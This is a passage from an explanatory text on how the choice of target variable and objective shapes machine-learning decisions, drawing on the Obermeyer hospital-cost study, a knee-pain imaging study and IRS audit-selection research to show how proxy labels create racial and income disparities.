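Slow model-building used to limit how many targets a team could try, but automated tools remove much of that limit. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this affects people's choices. Their 48 participants came from science and engineering fields and had all taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning.

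The participants imagined working for a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, they needed a model to find students with mental health problems, who would be offered therapy. In the other, they needed a model to find students whose academic performance had dropped. Each task came with ten yes-or-no survey answers to use as targets. For mental health, these ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently online grocery shopping". Participants could pick one answer or join two with "or", which made 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and showed its sensitivity, the share of students with that outcome that the model found.

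The software came in four versions. The baseline made no recommendations. "Relevance First" ranked the targets by how close their wording was to the goal, as scored by a language model. "Performance First" ranked them by sensitivity. "Pareto Front" used both measures, and put at the top every target for which no other target did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Each participant did both tasks, using a different version for each, so 24 people used each version.

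People who used the baseline or Performance First ended up with targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Relevance of the chosen target | Sensitivity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline against Relevance First | 1.14 lower | Higher (no effect size given) |
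| Baseline against Pareto Front | 1.16 lower | 0.84 higher |
| Performance First against Relevance First | 1.33 lower | 0.84 higher |
| Performance First against Pareto Front | 1.34 lower | 1.13 higher |

Even without any recommendation, the baseline group moved on average from highly relevant targets towards ones with higher sensitivity. They don't seem to have noticed, since people in all four groups rated their final choice as moderately relevant. One participant using Performance First described seeing that some targets had higher sensitivity and then thinking of reasons they might be relevant after all.

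Displaying a relevance score reduced the drift, whether or not the ranking also took sensitivity into account. Pareto Front users also looked at an average of 8.5 different targets, compared with 14.8 for baseline users. They took 286 seconds on average, compared with 402, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.098).

The score used to measure relevance in these results was also displayed in the two more successful versions, so some participants may simply have followed it. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with relevance scores based on the participants' own judgements, the gaps shrank. Performance First was still 0.84 below Pareto Front, but the baseline's gap fell to 0.75 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.066). The evidence that ranking by performance leads people to less relevant choices is therefore stronger than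 the evidence that quick feedback does so by itself.

Guo and colleagues also chose the survey answers so that relevant targets would be harder to predict, and they made the academic task by relabeling the mental health data. The experiment therefore shows what people do when relevance and performance conflict, but not how often that happens. Experts might also be less likely than students to favor a predictable target over a relevant one. As an easy precaution, the furniture chain can rank its four targets by relevance before anyone sees how well a model predicts them, though the experiment did not test this.

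### Should the chain predict anything?

A careful record could still make a prediction look respectable when nobody should be making it. Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization, their name for the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. The furniture chain's software is one of these systems.

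Two of their seven objections bear directly on the choice of target. One is that the target will nearly always differ somewhat from the construct. The other is that people may not be able to decide what to do from a good prediction alone. One student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and another because of failing courses. Extra help would do far more for the student who is failing, but a perfect prediction of dropping out would not distinguish them. Similarly, the furniture chain might gain more by letting women sell sofas than by ranking applicants, but no prediction of sales under the present arrangement would show this.

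Wang and colleagues checked the eight systems against all seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, and they supply 27 questions for developers to answer. But much of the evidence is indirect, which the researchers attribute partly to companies' secrecy. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven objections is partial, which can mean that it comes from a similar system.

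The main reply is that the alternatives are bad too. Human judgement is inconsistent and can be prejudiced. Wang and colleagues discuss a case for prediction by Johnson and Zhang, who argue that traditional eligibility rules have vague goals, that nobody tests whether they work, and that interest groups get their favoured categories added. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a forecast. For example, you can decide whether to carry an umbrella by knowing only whether it will rain, because the umbrella won't change the weather.

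Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case as simple as the umbrella. They also point out that formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. That is a good argument against complicated models, but someone still has to choose the target that a simple formula predicts.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) objects instead that critics of automated decisions often rely on underdeveloped ideas of legitimacy. It agrees with them that we should ask whether a system should have power over people before asking whether it uses that power fairly. Wang and colleagues avoided choosing a theory of legitimacy and asked only that systems achieve their own stated goals. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they nevertheless called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal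 version, they claimed more narrowly that predictive optimization's problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) takes a middle position, that statistical rules should be reserved for decisions with simple outcomes. Whether a customer repaid a loan is a much simpler outcome than whether someone is a good employee. Wang and colleagues are less troubled by low-stakes uses such as travel advertising, and they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. The record therefore also needs to include what the organisation would do without a prediction.

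One option they suggest is a partial lottery, which draws names from everyone who meets a minimum standard. This could suit the furniture chain, though not decisions such as bail. Ana, Beth, Carl and David each get a job under exactly two of the four targets, so a lottery would give them the same chances as picking a target at random. Unless the chain can explain why one of its targets is better than the others, it has little reason to prefer the software over a lottery.

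## Testing the target: does the label measure what matters?

The furniture chain could not tell which of its four targets came closest to a person's real contribution. An organisation can test its label if it has a second measure that comes closer than the label to what it wants to measure. The test has three steps.

1. Find the second measure, H. It should not depend on the label, and people who know the field should accept it as evidence of the construct.
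2. Compare the groups at equal scores. Among people with the same score R, work out each group's average label and each group's average H. If the score means the same thing for groups A and B, then E[H | R, A] = E[H | R, B].
3. Retrain the model on other labels. Keep the people, the features and the training method fixed, so that any change in who gets selected comes from the label.

Suppose people with equal scores have equal labels in both groups but unequal H. The model then predicts the label properly for both groups, but the label is a poor guide to the construct for at least one of them. If the labels differ too, there is also a problem with the model's data or fit.

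The second step does not distinguish a wrong target from careless recording, so the investigator also has to ask whether someone could correct the label's entries without changing what the column means.

### A score that was right about costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example of this test. American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

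The product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs but not race, to predict what a patient's care will cost the following year. The hospital they worked with automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. A quick look at the scores would have found nothing wrong, since the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th. But Black patients were also much sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions on average against 1.2. The comparison has to be between people with equal scores:

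| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, Black and White patients' costs differed by 3 or 4 percent, but their number of conditions differed by 26 percent. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for cost but not for health, and a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get into the programme. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

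Cost doesn't reflect illness equally for Black and White patients because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. It spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than on White patients with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even insured people may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Many Black patients have less trust in the health system, and doctors may treat them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the preventive care their doctor recommended when the doctor was Black.

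More data would not have removed this bias. Suppose that a White patient with four conditions will cost $12,000 next year, and a Black patient with four conditions will cost $10,200. A perfect model of costs would rank the Black patient lower, even without race as an input, because last year's claims already reflect the lower spending. More claims data would only bring an imperfect model's predictions closer to those two figures. The claims records also contain no errors to correct, since they show what insurers actually paid. This is a construct gap, like the city's use of complaints.

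### Changing only the label

For the third step, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, which was total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

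| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The patients, features and method stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the label was a source of the bias.

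Obermeyer and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest. The model that predicts conditions finds patients who account for 12.1 percent of all costs, down from 16.5 percent. The drop is 4.4 percentage points, but that is more than a quarter of the costs that the first model captured. However, the patients the hospital reaches with the new model account for about 40 percent more of the chronic conditions and almost as much of the avoidable costs.

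Whether that is a good trade depends on what the programme is for. There were reasons to choose cost as the target. Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So even a hospital with no interest in race has a reason to use avoidable costs or chronic conditions as the target instead. Both are still proxies, because the hospital really wants to know who will benefit most from the programme.

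Doctors had a say in who enrolled and could have corrected for the label, but they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.83). Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9 percent.

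### What the 46.5 percent figure means

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients the commercial software had placed above that threshold. They then repeatedly swapped a White patient above it for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

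No hospital could have done this at the time, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have. It also moves only Black patients in and only White patients out, so a very sick White patient below the line stays there. The result shows how large the disparity was, but it doesn't predict what a new label would achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly presents the rise to 46.5 percent as the effect of predicting illness instead of cost. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the share was 26.7 percent.

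A third result came from the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the software's sample, features and training process, but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This is the best evidence that the repair works at full scale, though it compares patients' health at equal scores and does not measure how many Black patients would have joined a programme. The index still includes cost, which may explain some of the remaining excess.

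### What happened after 2019

Government Technology reports that on October 25, 2019, the day Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group about a product called Impact Pro. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. Their letter, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, objected specifically to the reliance on "historic spending". The regulators had therefore identified the target as the problem, and did not ask for more data on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues kept working with the manufacturer without pay, and hoped to get better health measures into a later version.

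The original data contain private medical information, so the researchers released a synthetic copy, which is now a standard dataset for testing new methods. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used it to separate two possible causes of a gap between groups. The score may underestimate illness in everyone with a complicated medical history, and Black patients more often have such histories. Or it may underestimate illness in Black patients more than in White patients with similar histories.

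To find out, Modenesi and colleagues sorted patients into "pockets" of people whose features predict similar levels of illness, and converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of conditions. They detected no average error across all patients, because the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third and too much for everyone else, and the two errors cancelled out. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest third, where the score was too low for both races, but a gap between Black and White patients remained within that third. Both explanations were therefore partly right, and a better label should also help the sickest White patients.

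### A label that came from patients

Sometimes the people a system assesses can supply the better measure. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a five-level scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black Americans tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or other problems outside the knee might be making their pain worse, or the scale might miss damage inside it. The two explanations call for different treatments.

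In a study published in 2021, researchers tested this by changing the label. They had X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 American patients. They trained a neural network to predict a patient's own pain score from an X-ray, then tested it on 1,295 patients left out of the training. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade from a doctor, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 percent of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43 percent.

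The network's only input was the X-ray, so much of the unexplained pain must be associated with something visible in the knee. Its scores also predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race.

The researchers also varied the training data. When they removed all Black patients from it, the network's scores explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grades did. With mixed training sets of the same size, the scores explained 4.9 times as much on average. Replacing the label helped even without Black patients in the data, and including them helped much more, so both the label and the data needed fixing.

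Patients' reports are also an imperfect label. Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain*, found that physically demanding work and obesity each explain about a third of the difference in knee pain between people with more and less education. A model that predicted pain from job histories would reflect heavy lifting, which would be little help to a surgeon deciding whether to replace a joint. Restricting the network to X-rays reduces this problem.

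The network explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the doctors' grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relied on. Using its scores in place of the grades would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11 to 22 percent, but the study could not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

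### Several acceptable outcomes and a forbidden one

An organisation may have no second measure that it trusts more than the label, but several imperfect measures and something that the model should definitely not be predicting. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for this situation. Discriminant validity is a term from psychology, where a questionnaire about depression has it if the questionnaire does not really measure something else, such as anxiety.

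The investigator starts with a finished model, one or more acceptable outcomes and a forbidden one. Using cases set aside for this, the investigator rescales the model's scores separately for each outcome to turn them into probabilities. For each person, the investigator then calculates the model's loss on each outcome, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and ranks the losses from smallest to largest. If there are three acceptable outcomes and the model predicts all four equally well, the forbidden outcome's average rank will be 2.5. The model passes if that average is higher than chance would explain, which means the model predicts the forbidden outcome worse than the acceptable ones.

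Coston tried this on a law school admissions model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but failed when it was race. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. A second model, trained so that its scores would not reveal race, also failed.

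These failures are weaker evidence than they look. In this dataset, 93 percent of students are white. A model with no information about individual students could give each of them a 0.93 chance of being white, for an average log loss of about 0.25. For first-year grades, it could do no better than give each student a 0.5 chance of being above the median, for a loss of 0.69. After the rescaling, even random scores would therefore seem to predict race better than they predict grades, and would fail the test. A fairer test would compare how much the model being tested improves on these baselines for each outcome.

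The first model's AUC is a better reason to worry about it. AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, and it does not depend on how common an outcome is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, which it was supposed to predict. The second model's scores correlated weakly with race (0.10) and slightly more strongly with each of the acceptable outcomes, so its failure may mean very little.

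Coston treats any failure as inconclusive. The first step should be to collect more evaluation cases, in case the sample was too small. If the model still fails, Coston recommends revisiting the problem formulation rather than adjusting the model until it passes. If a model trained on another acceptable outcome then passes, the original target was probably at fault.

A model can pass this test with the wrong label. One that predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race would pass, even if re-arrest is a poor guide to who commits crimes. Race would also have been the wrong forbidden outcome for the hospital's software. Its scores were badly biased, but they probably didn't predict race well, because Black and White patients had nearly the same average score. An investigator would have needed to suspect something more specific, such as past access to care, and use that as the forbidden outcome.

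### How many people does the choice of target affect?

A hospital might decide that total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions are all defensible targets. It can then ask how many patients would gain or lose a place depending on which it picks. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, give a way to calculate this. They train one model for each target, put the predictions on a common scale and combine them:

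score = α₁ × (predicted total costs) + α₂ × (predicted avoidable costs) + α₃ × (predicted conditions).

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A patient is "stable" if they get a place under all possible weights, and "flippable" if they get one under only some. All four of the furniture chain's applicants were flippable.

On the synthetic hospital data, nearly 5 percent of cases were flippable when the target varied. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues kept a single target and varied the model among those that predicted it almost equally well, only about 1 to 2 percent were flippable, depending on the target. A team that compares many models of total cost is therefore working on the choice that affects fewer cases.

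But the choice of target does not affect every patient. When the researchers selected the top 10 percent of patients, more than half of the places went to the same people whatever weights they used. The hospital can defend those places without settling which target to use, and can concentrate on the patients whose selection depends on it.

The method can also find the weights that select the most Black patients. On these data, those weights were 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for chronic conditions, which is almost the same as predicting chronic conditions alone. This search is useful if the hospital considers all the targets equally good, but it does not test whether any of them is valid. If every available label understates the illness of the same group, every mixture will too, and a sick patient from that group could be turned down whatever weights are chosen.

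### When the second measure is biased too

The chronic conditions in the hospital study came from diagnoses, and a patient has to see a doctor to get one. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared what 134,513 participants in a large American research programme reported about their health with their electronic medical records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the records were more likely to omit a reported condition if the participant had delayed care or had trouble paying for it. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, it was missing from the records of 47 percent of those with poor access to care and 41 percent of the others. White participants were much more likely than Black or Hispanic participants to have had no trouble getting care.

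In the hospital study, this kind of error would probably hide some of the bias. If the records missed 10 percent of White patients' conditions and 15 percent of Black patients', the true averages at the 97th percentile would be about 4.2 and 5.6, and the gap would be 1.4 conditions instead of 1. Obermeyer and colleagues would still be right that the score was biased. But a model retrained on diagnoses would continue to underestimate how sick Black patients are, and checking it against the same diagnoses would not reveal the error.

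An error in the other direction could make a fair score look biased. If doctors diagnosed one group with conditions its members did not have, that group would seem sicker than others with the same score. A hospital that then switched to predicting diagnoses would introduce a bias.

The programme could also distort the comparison. If it quickly improved enrolled patients' health, their conditions at the end of the year would understate how much they had needed help. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this in several ways and ruled out a large effect.

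For these reasons, *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating medical software before hospitals use it, compares predictions with an independent measure of need only as a diagnostic, and a system does not pass or fail on the result.

The best protection is to use several measures that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. A blood test does not depend on whether a doctor wrote down a diagnosis, although someone still has to order it, and instruments can be biased, as pulse oximeters are. Patients' own reports can fill gaps in the records, but patients may not know the name of a condition or may prefer not to mention it. Zink and colleagues found that drug use disorders appeared more often in the records than in the survey answers. In the hospital study, the diagnoses, blood pressure readings and blood tests all showed Black patients to be sicker at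 equal scores, so a fault in any one of these measures is unlikely to have produced the result. If they had disagreed, the hospital would have needed to find out which records were wrong before choosing a new label.

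## Testing the objective: hold the data fixed and change the goal

Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label when they retrained the hospital's model. The same test works for any part of the objective, including the loss and the decision rule. If the disparity shrinks or reverses under a new objective, it came at least partly from the old one.

The test requires outcomes for everyone the system could have selected, and most organisations have them only for the people they did select. American tax records are an exception. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, checking each return almost line by line. Nearly 72,000 of these audits cover the years 2010 to 2014. Because the sample is random, it avoids the problem of selective labels, and researchers can calculate what any selection rule would have found. Even these audits miss some evasion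 by people with high incomes.

### Wrongly claimed credits or all unpaid tax

The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Because such estimates are imperfect, the researchers calculated a range for the audit gap. Using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

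Much of the racial gap in audit rates comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers with low to moderate incomes that the IRS can pay out as a refund. The IRS audits claimants more than most other taxpayers, but more frequent claiming by Black taxpayers, which others had suggested as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. Among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black taxpayers and 1.04 percent of others, and these figures come from the low end of the researchers' range. The IRS also audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

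Perhaps the IRS was targeting the largest sums owed, and Black claimants owed more of them. Elzayn and colleagues checked this with an oracle, an imaginary rule that chooses whom to audit based on what every audit would find. They also trained a model on the random audits to predict those findings from information the IRS has when it chooses whom to audit. They then repeated both exercises with a narrower goal, finding refundable credits that people had wrongly claimed. In every version, 1.45 percent of claimants are audited, the same share as the IRS audited.

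| How the IRS chooses among EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Black claimants face more audits than others when the goal is to find overclaimed credits, and fewer when the goal is to find unpaid tax of any kind. Better records would not have closed the first gap, because even if the IRS had known the exact amount of every overclaim, it would have audited Black claimants almost twice as often as others.

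The two goals select different people because they prioritise different kinds of misreporting. A credit has a maximum, which limits how much someone can gain by wrongly claiming a child, but there is no such limit on hidden business income. Some EITC claimants have high incomes but hide enough to seem eligible. This group is disproportionately non-Black. About 0.21 percent of non-Black claimants are among the top 1 percent of business-income underreporters, compared with 0.05 percent of Black claimants.

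But mistakes about children are more common on Black claimants' returns. Auditors disallowed at least one dependent on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the rules are partly responsible, because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. Of the returns that the credit oracle picks, 80 percent have a mistake about a dependent and 27 percent have hidden business income. For the total-tax oracle, the figures are 27 and 86 percent.

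The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so outsiders can't confirm directly that it was looking for overclaimed credits, but there is good evidence that it was. Government documents describe its main EITC audit programme as a way to find people who don't qualify for credits. Real audits were strongly associated with predicted overclaims, but much less with predicted total unpaid tax. The simulated credit model also produced nearly the same racial gap as the real audits.

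The White House budget office lists the EITC and two similar credits as especially prone to improper payments, which is a reason to look for overclaims. But Congress did not require the IRS to put overclaims ahead of other unpaid tax. The total-tax model would also find more money. The returns it picked had an average of $10,164 in unpaid tax, compared with $5,952 for those picked by the credit model.

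### What the prediction model added

The choice of goal explains only part of the gap. The actual audit rates for Black and other claimants differed by 1.96 percentage points. The credit oracle gives a difference of 1.08 points, and the model that predicts overclaims gives 1.75. Imperfect prediction therefore made the simulated gap about 60 percent larger than real differences in overclaiming would have.

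Some of this gap may come from incomplete data. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child belongs on a return, and the father's details are missing substantially more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues also found uneven errors in the score the IRS uses to judge whether someone has wrongly claimed a child. They think changing the features could narrow the gap without finding many fewer overclaims, but call their evidence for this only suggestive.

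The effect of prediction errors depends on the goal, so the disparity can't be split into fixed shares of 1.08 points for the goal and most of the rest for the prediction model. Under the other goal, the errors push the gap the opposite way. If the IRS knew everyone's total unpaid tax, the Black audit rate would be 0.89 points *below* the rate for others. When it has to predict total unpaid tax, the rate is 1.26 points below.

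### Whether someone owes tax, or how much

A team that has settled on total unpaid tax still has to choose between predicting the chance that a person owes more (classification) and predicting how much more they owe (regression). If δ is the tax a person has failed to report and x is what the IRS knows about them, a classifier might estimate P(δ > $200 | x), and a regression model would estimate E[δ | x].

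Suppose the IRS is choosing between two taxpayers:

| Taxpayer | Chance of unpaid tax | Amount if unpaid | Expected amount | Cost of audit | Expected amount per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 95% | $1,000 | $950 | $25 | $38 |
| Frank | 40% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $20 |

A classifier ranks Erin first because she is more likely to owe something, while a regression model ranks Frank first because the amount he is expected to owe is much larger. Both models could be perfectly accurate and trained on the same returns.

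*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) uses the random audits to compare the two approaches, focusing on income rather than race. In 2014, the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 more often than people in any higher tenth of the income distribution, although both the rate and the amount of underreporting are highest among top earners.

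Black and colleagues first tried better classifiers. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple method close to the one the IRS has long used, would have found about $6 billion a year. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was much better at avoiding people who owed nothing, but it found only half as much money. It mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth. They suggest that misreporting is easier to predict at lower incomes, so a model that favors near-certain cases will select people there.

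They then added fairness constraints to the random forest, treating each tenth of the income distribution as a group. Demographic parity requires the same audit rate in every group. Equal true positive rates require that people who underreported have the same chance of an audit whatever their income. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who did not underreport. Finally, they dropped the constraints and switched to regression. The table assumes that the IRS audits 0.644 percent of taxpayers, or roughly 1.1 million people, each year.

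| Model | Unpaid tax found | Audits that find nothing | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest classifier | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Classifier with demographic parity | $2.75bn | 8.0% | $0.07bn |
| Classifier with equal true positive rates | $0.69bn | 12.4% | $0.15bn |
| Classifier with equalized odds | $0.53bn | 13.6% | $0.15bn |
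| Classifier with audit rates that never fall as income rises | $3.00bn | 4.0% | $0.10bn |
| Random forest regression | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Oracle | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

Audits selected by regression found more than three times as much unpaid tax as those selected by the plain classifier, and audit rates rose with income almost as they did under the oracle. None of the constraints came close to these results, and two of them lost more than three-quarters of the revenue and still assigned too few audits to the top of the income range.

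Some of that failure comes from the way Black and colleagues imposed the constraints. They applied them during training to the model's predictions for everybody, but the IRS audits only the very top of the ranking, where a constraint that holds for the whole population may not hold. The "demographic parity" model did not give each income group the same audit rate. When they instead required the final audit rates never to fall as income rises, they spread audits more evenly at a cost of only $50 million. But within each income group, the model still chose the people most likely to owe *something*. The oracle would have chosen only 1 percent of the audits this model selected, compared with 23 percent for regression.

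The drawback of regression is that 23.3 percent of its audits would find less than $200 in unpaid tax, up from 3.5 percent. About 220,000 more people a year would go through the paperwork and worry of an audit despite owing little or nothing.

However, switching to regression might not help with the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the gap among EITC claimants came from predicting dollars of overclaimed credits rather than the chance of an overclaim. The choice of which kind of unpaid tax to look for mattered more for the racial gap.

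### When the money runs out

Black and colleagues' main comparison fixes the number of audits, but an agency's budget is also limited. Most audits of poorer people are letters asking for documents, while richer people are more likely to meet an examiner in person. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes may cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

With one audit left, the IRS should pick Frank, because his expected $20,000 minus a $1,000 cost is much more than Erin's $950 minus $25. With $1,000 left to spend, it could audit Frank and expect $20,000, or audit 40 people like Erin and expect $38,000. So if its budget is the limit, the IRS finds the most unpaid tax by ranking people by expected unpaid tax per dollar of audit cost.

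Black and colleagues gave each model a budget of $125 million, about what they estimate the IRS spent on examiners' time in an average year, and ranked people this way. With every model, nearly all the audits went to people with lower incomes. When they ignored costs and worked down each model's list until the money ran out, the regression list yielded $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the classifier's, because the budget went to a small number of expensive audits. Regression therefore needs a bigger budget for its advantage to appear.

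Elzayn and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about EITC claimants. An audit of a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS looked for all unpaid tax and kept the number of audits the same, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent. Based on these averages, an audit would cost about $310 more and find about $4,200 more. The extra spending is worthwhile if the agency has the money and enough trained examiners, but in the short term it may have to do fewer audits. When the researchers kept the share of business returns fixed in another simulation, more Black taxpayers were selected under the total-tax goal than before, but still fewer than under the credit goal.

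Audits by letter are also cheap partly because the IRS treats silence as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 percent of EITC audits by mail ended with a finding against the taxpayer because the reply was missing or inadequate, or the letter never arrived. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS counts these cases as successes when it measures how often audits find something. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to respond. Since the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up choosing the kinds of returns whose owners don't answer letters. This is a construct gap, because a missing reply is not the same as unpaid tax.

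### What the IRS has changed

In a 2023 letter to the Senate, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel said the agency was considering a change of goal, such as "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims" (quoted in L.A. Focus, *Report Finds Blacks Audited Three to Five Times More Than Non-Black Taxpayers*). In a second letter that September, the agency promised fewer audits of refundable credits and two trials of new selection methods (IRS, 2023). It had also changed how its risk score uses information about where children live.

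The most visible result was the cut in audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), shows that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 a year later. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the racial gap among taxpayers as a whole. But if the IRS halved the number of audits and kept choosing people the same way, the audit rates among claimants would fall from 3.00 and 1.04 percent to roughly 1.5 and 0.5 percent, and a Black claimant would still be about three times as likely to be audited.

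The IRS and the Social Security Administration have also filled in many of the parents' Social Security numbers that were missing from IRS data. This worked better for mothers than for fathers, and numbers are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers.

One of the two trials tests a machine-learning model that should be better at finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, so it improves prediction of the old target. If Elzayn and colleagues' simulation is right, even a perfect version would audit 2.31 percent of Black claimants and 1.23 percent of others. The second trial looks at business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or other refundable credits. The IRS set it up to explore the finding about total unpaid tax, so it is much closer to changing the goal, although it covers only audits by mail and only one kind of mistake. The second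 trial began in August 2024, and the IRS expected no preliminary results before June 2025.

TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable target for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. IRS officials also said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of an audit. This principle does not settle which goal to choose, because "level" could mean the probability of noncompliance, which is higher for Erin, or the expected amount of unpaid tax, which is higher for Frank.

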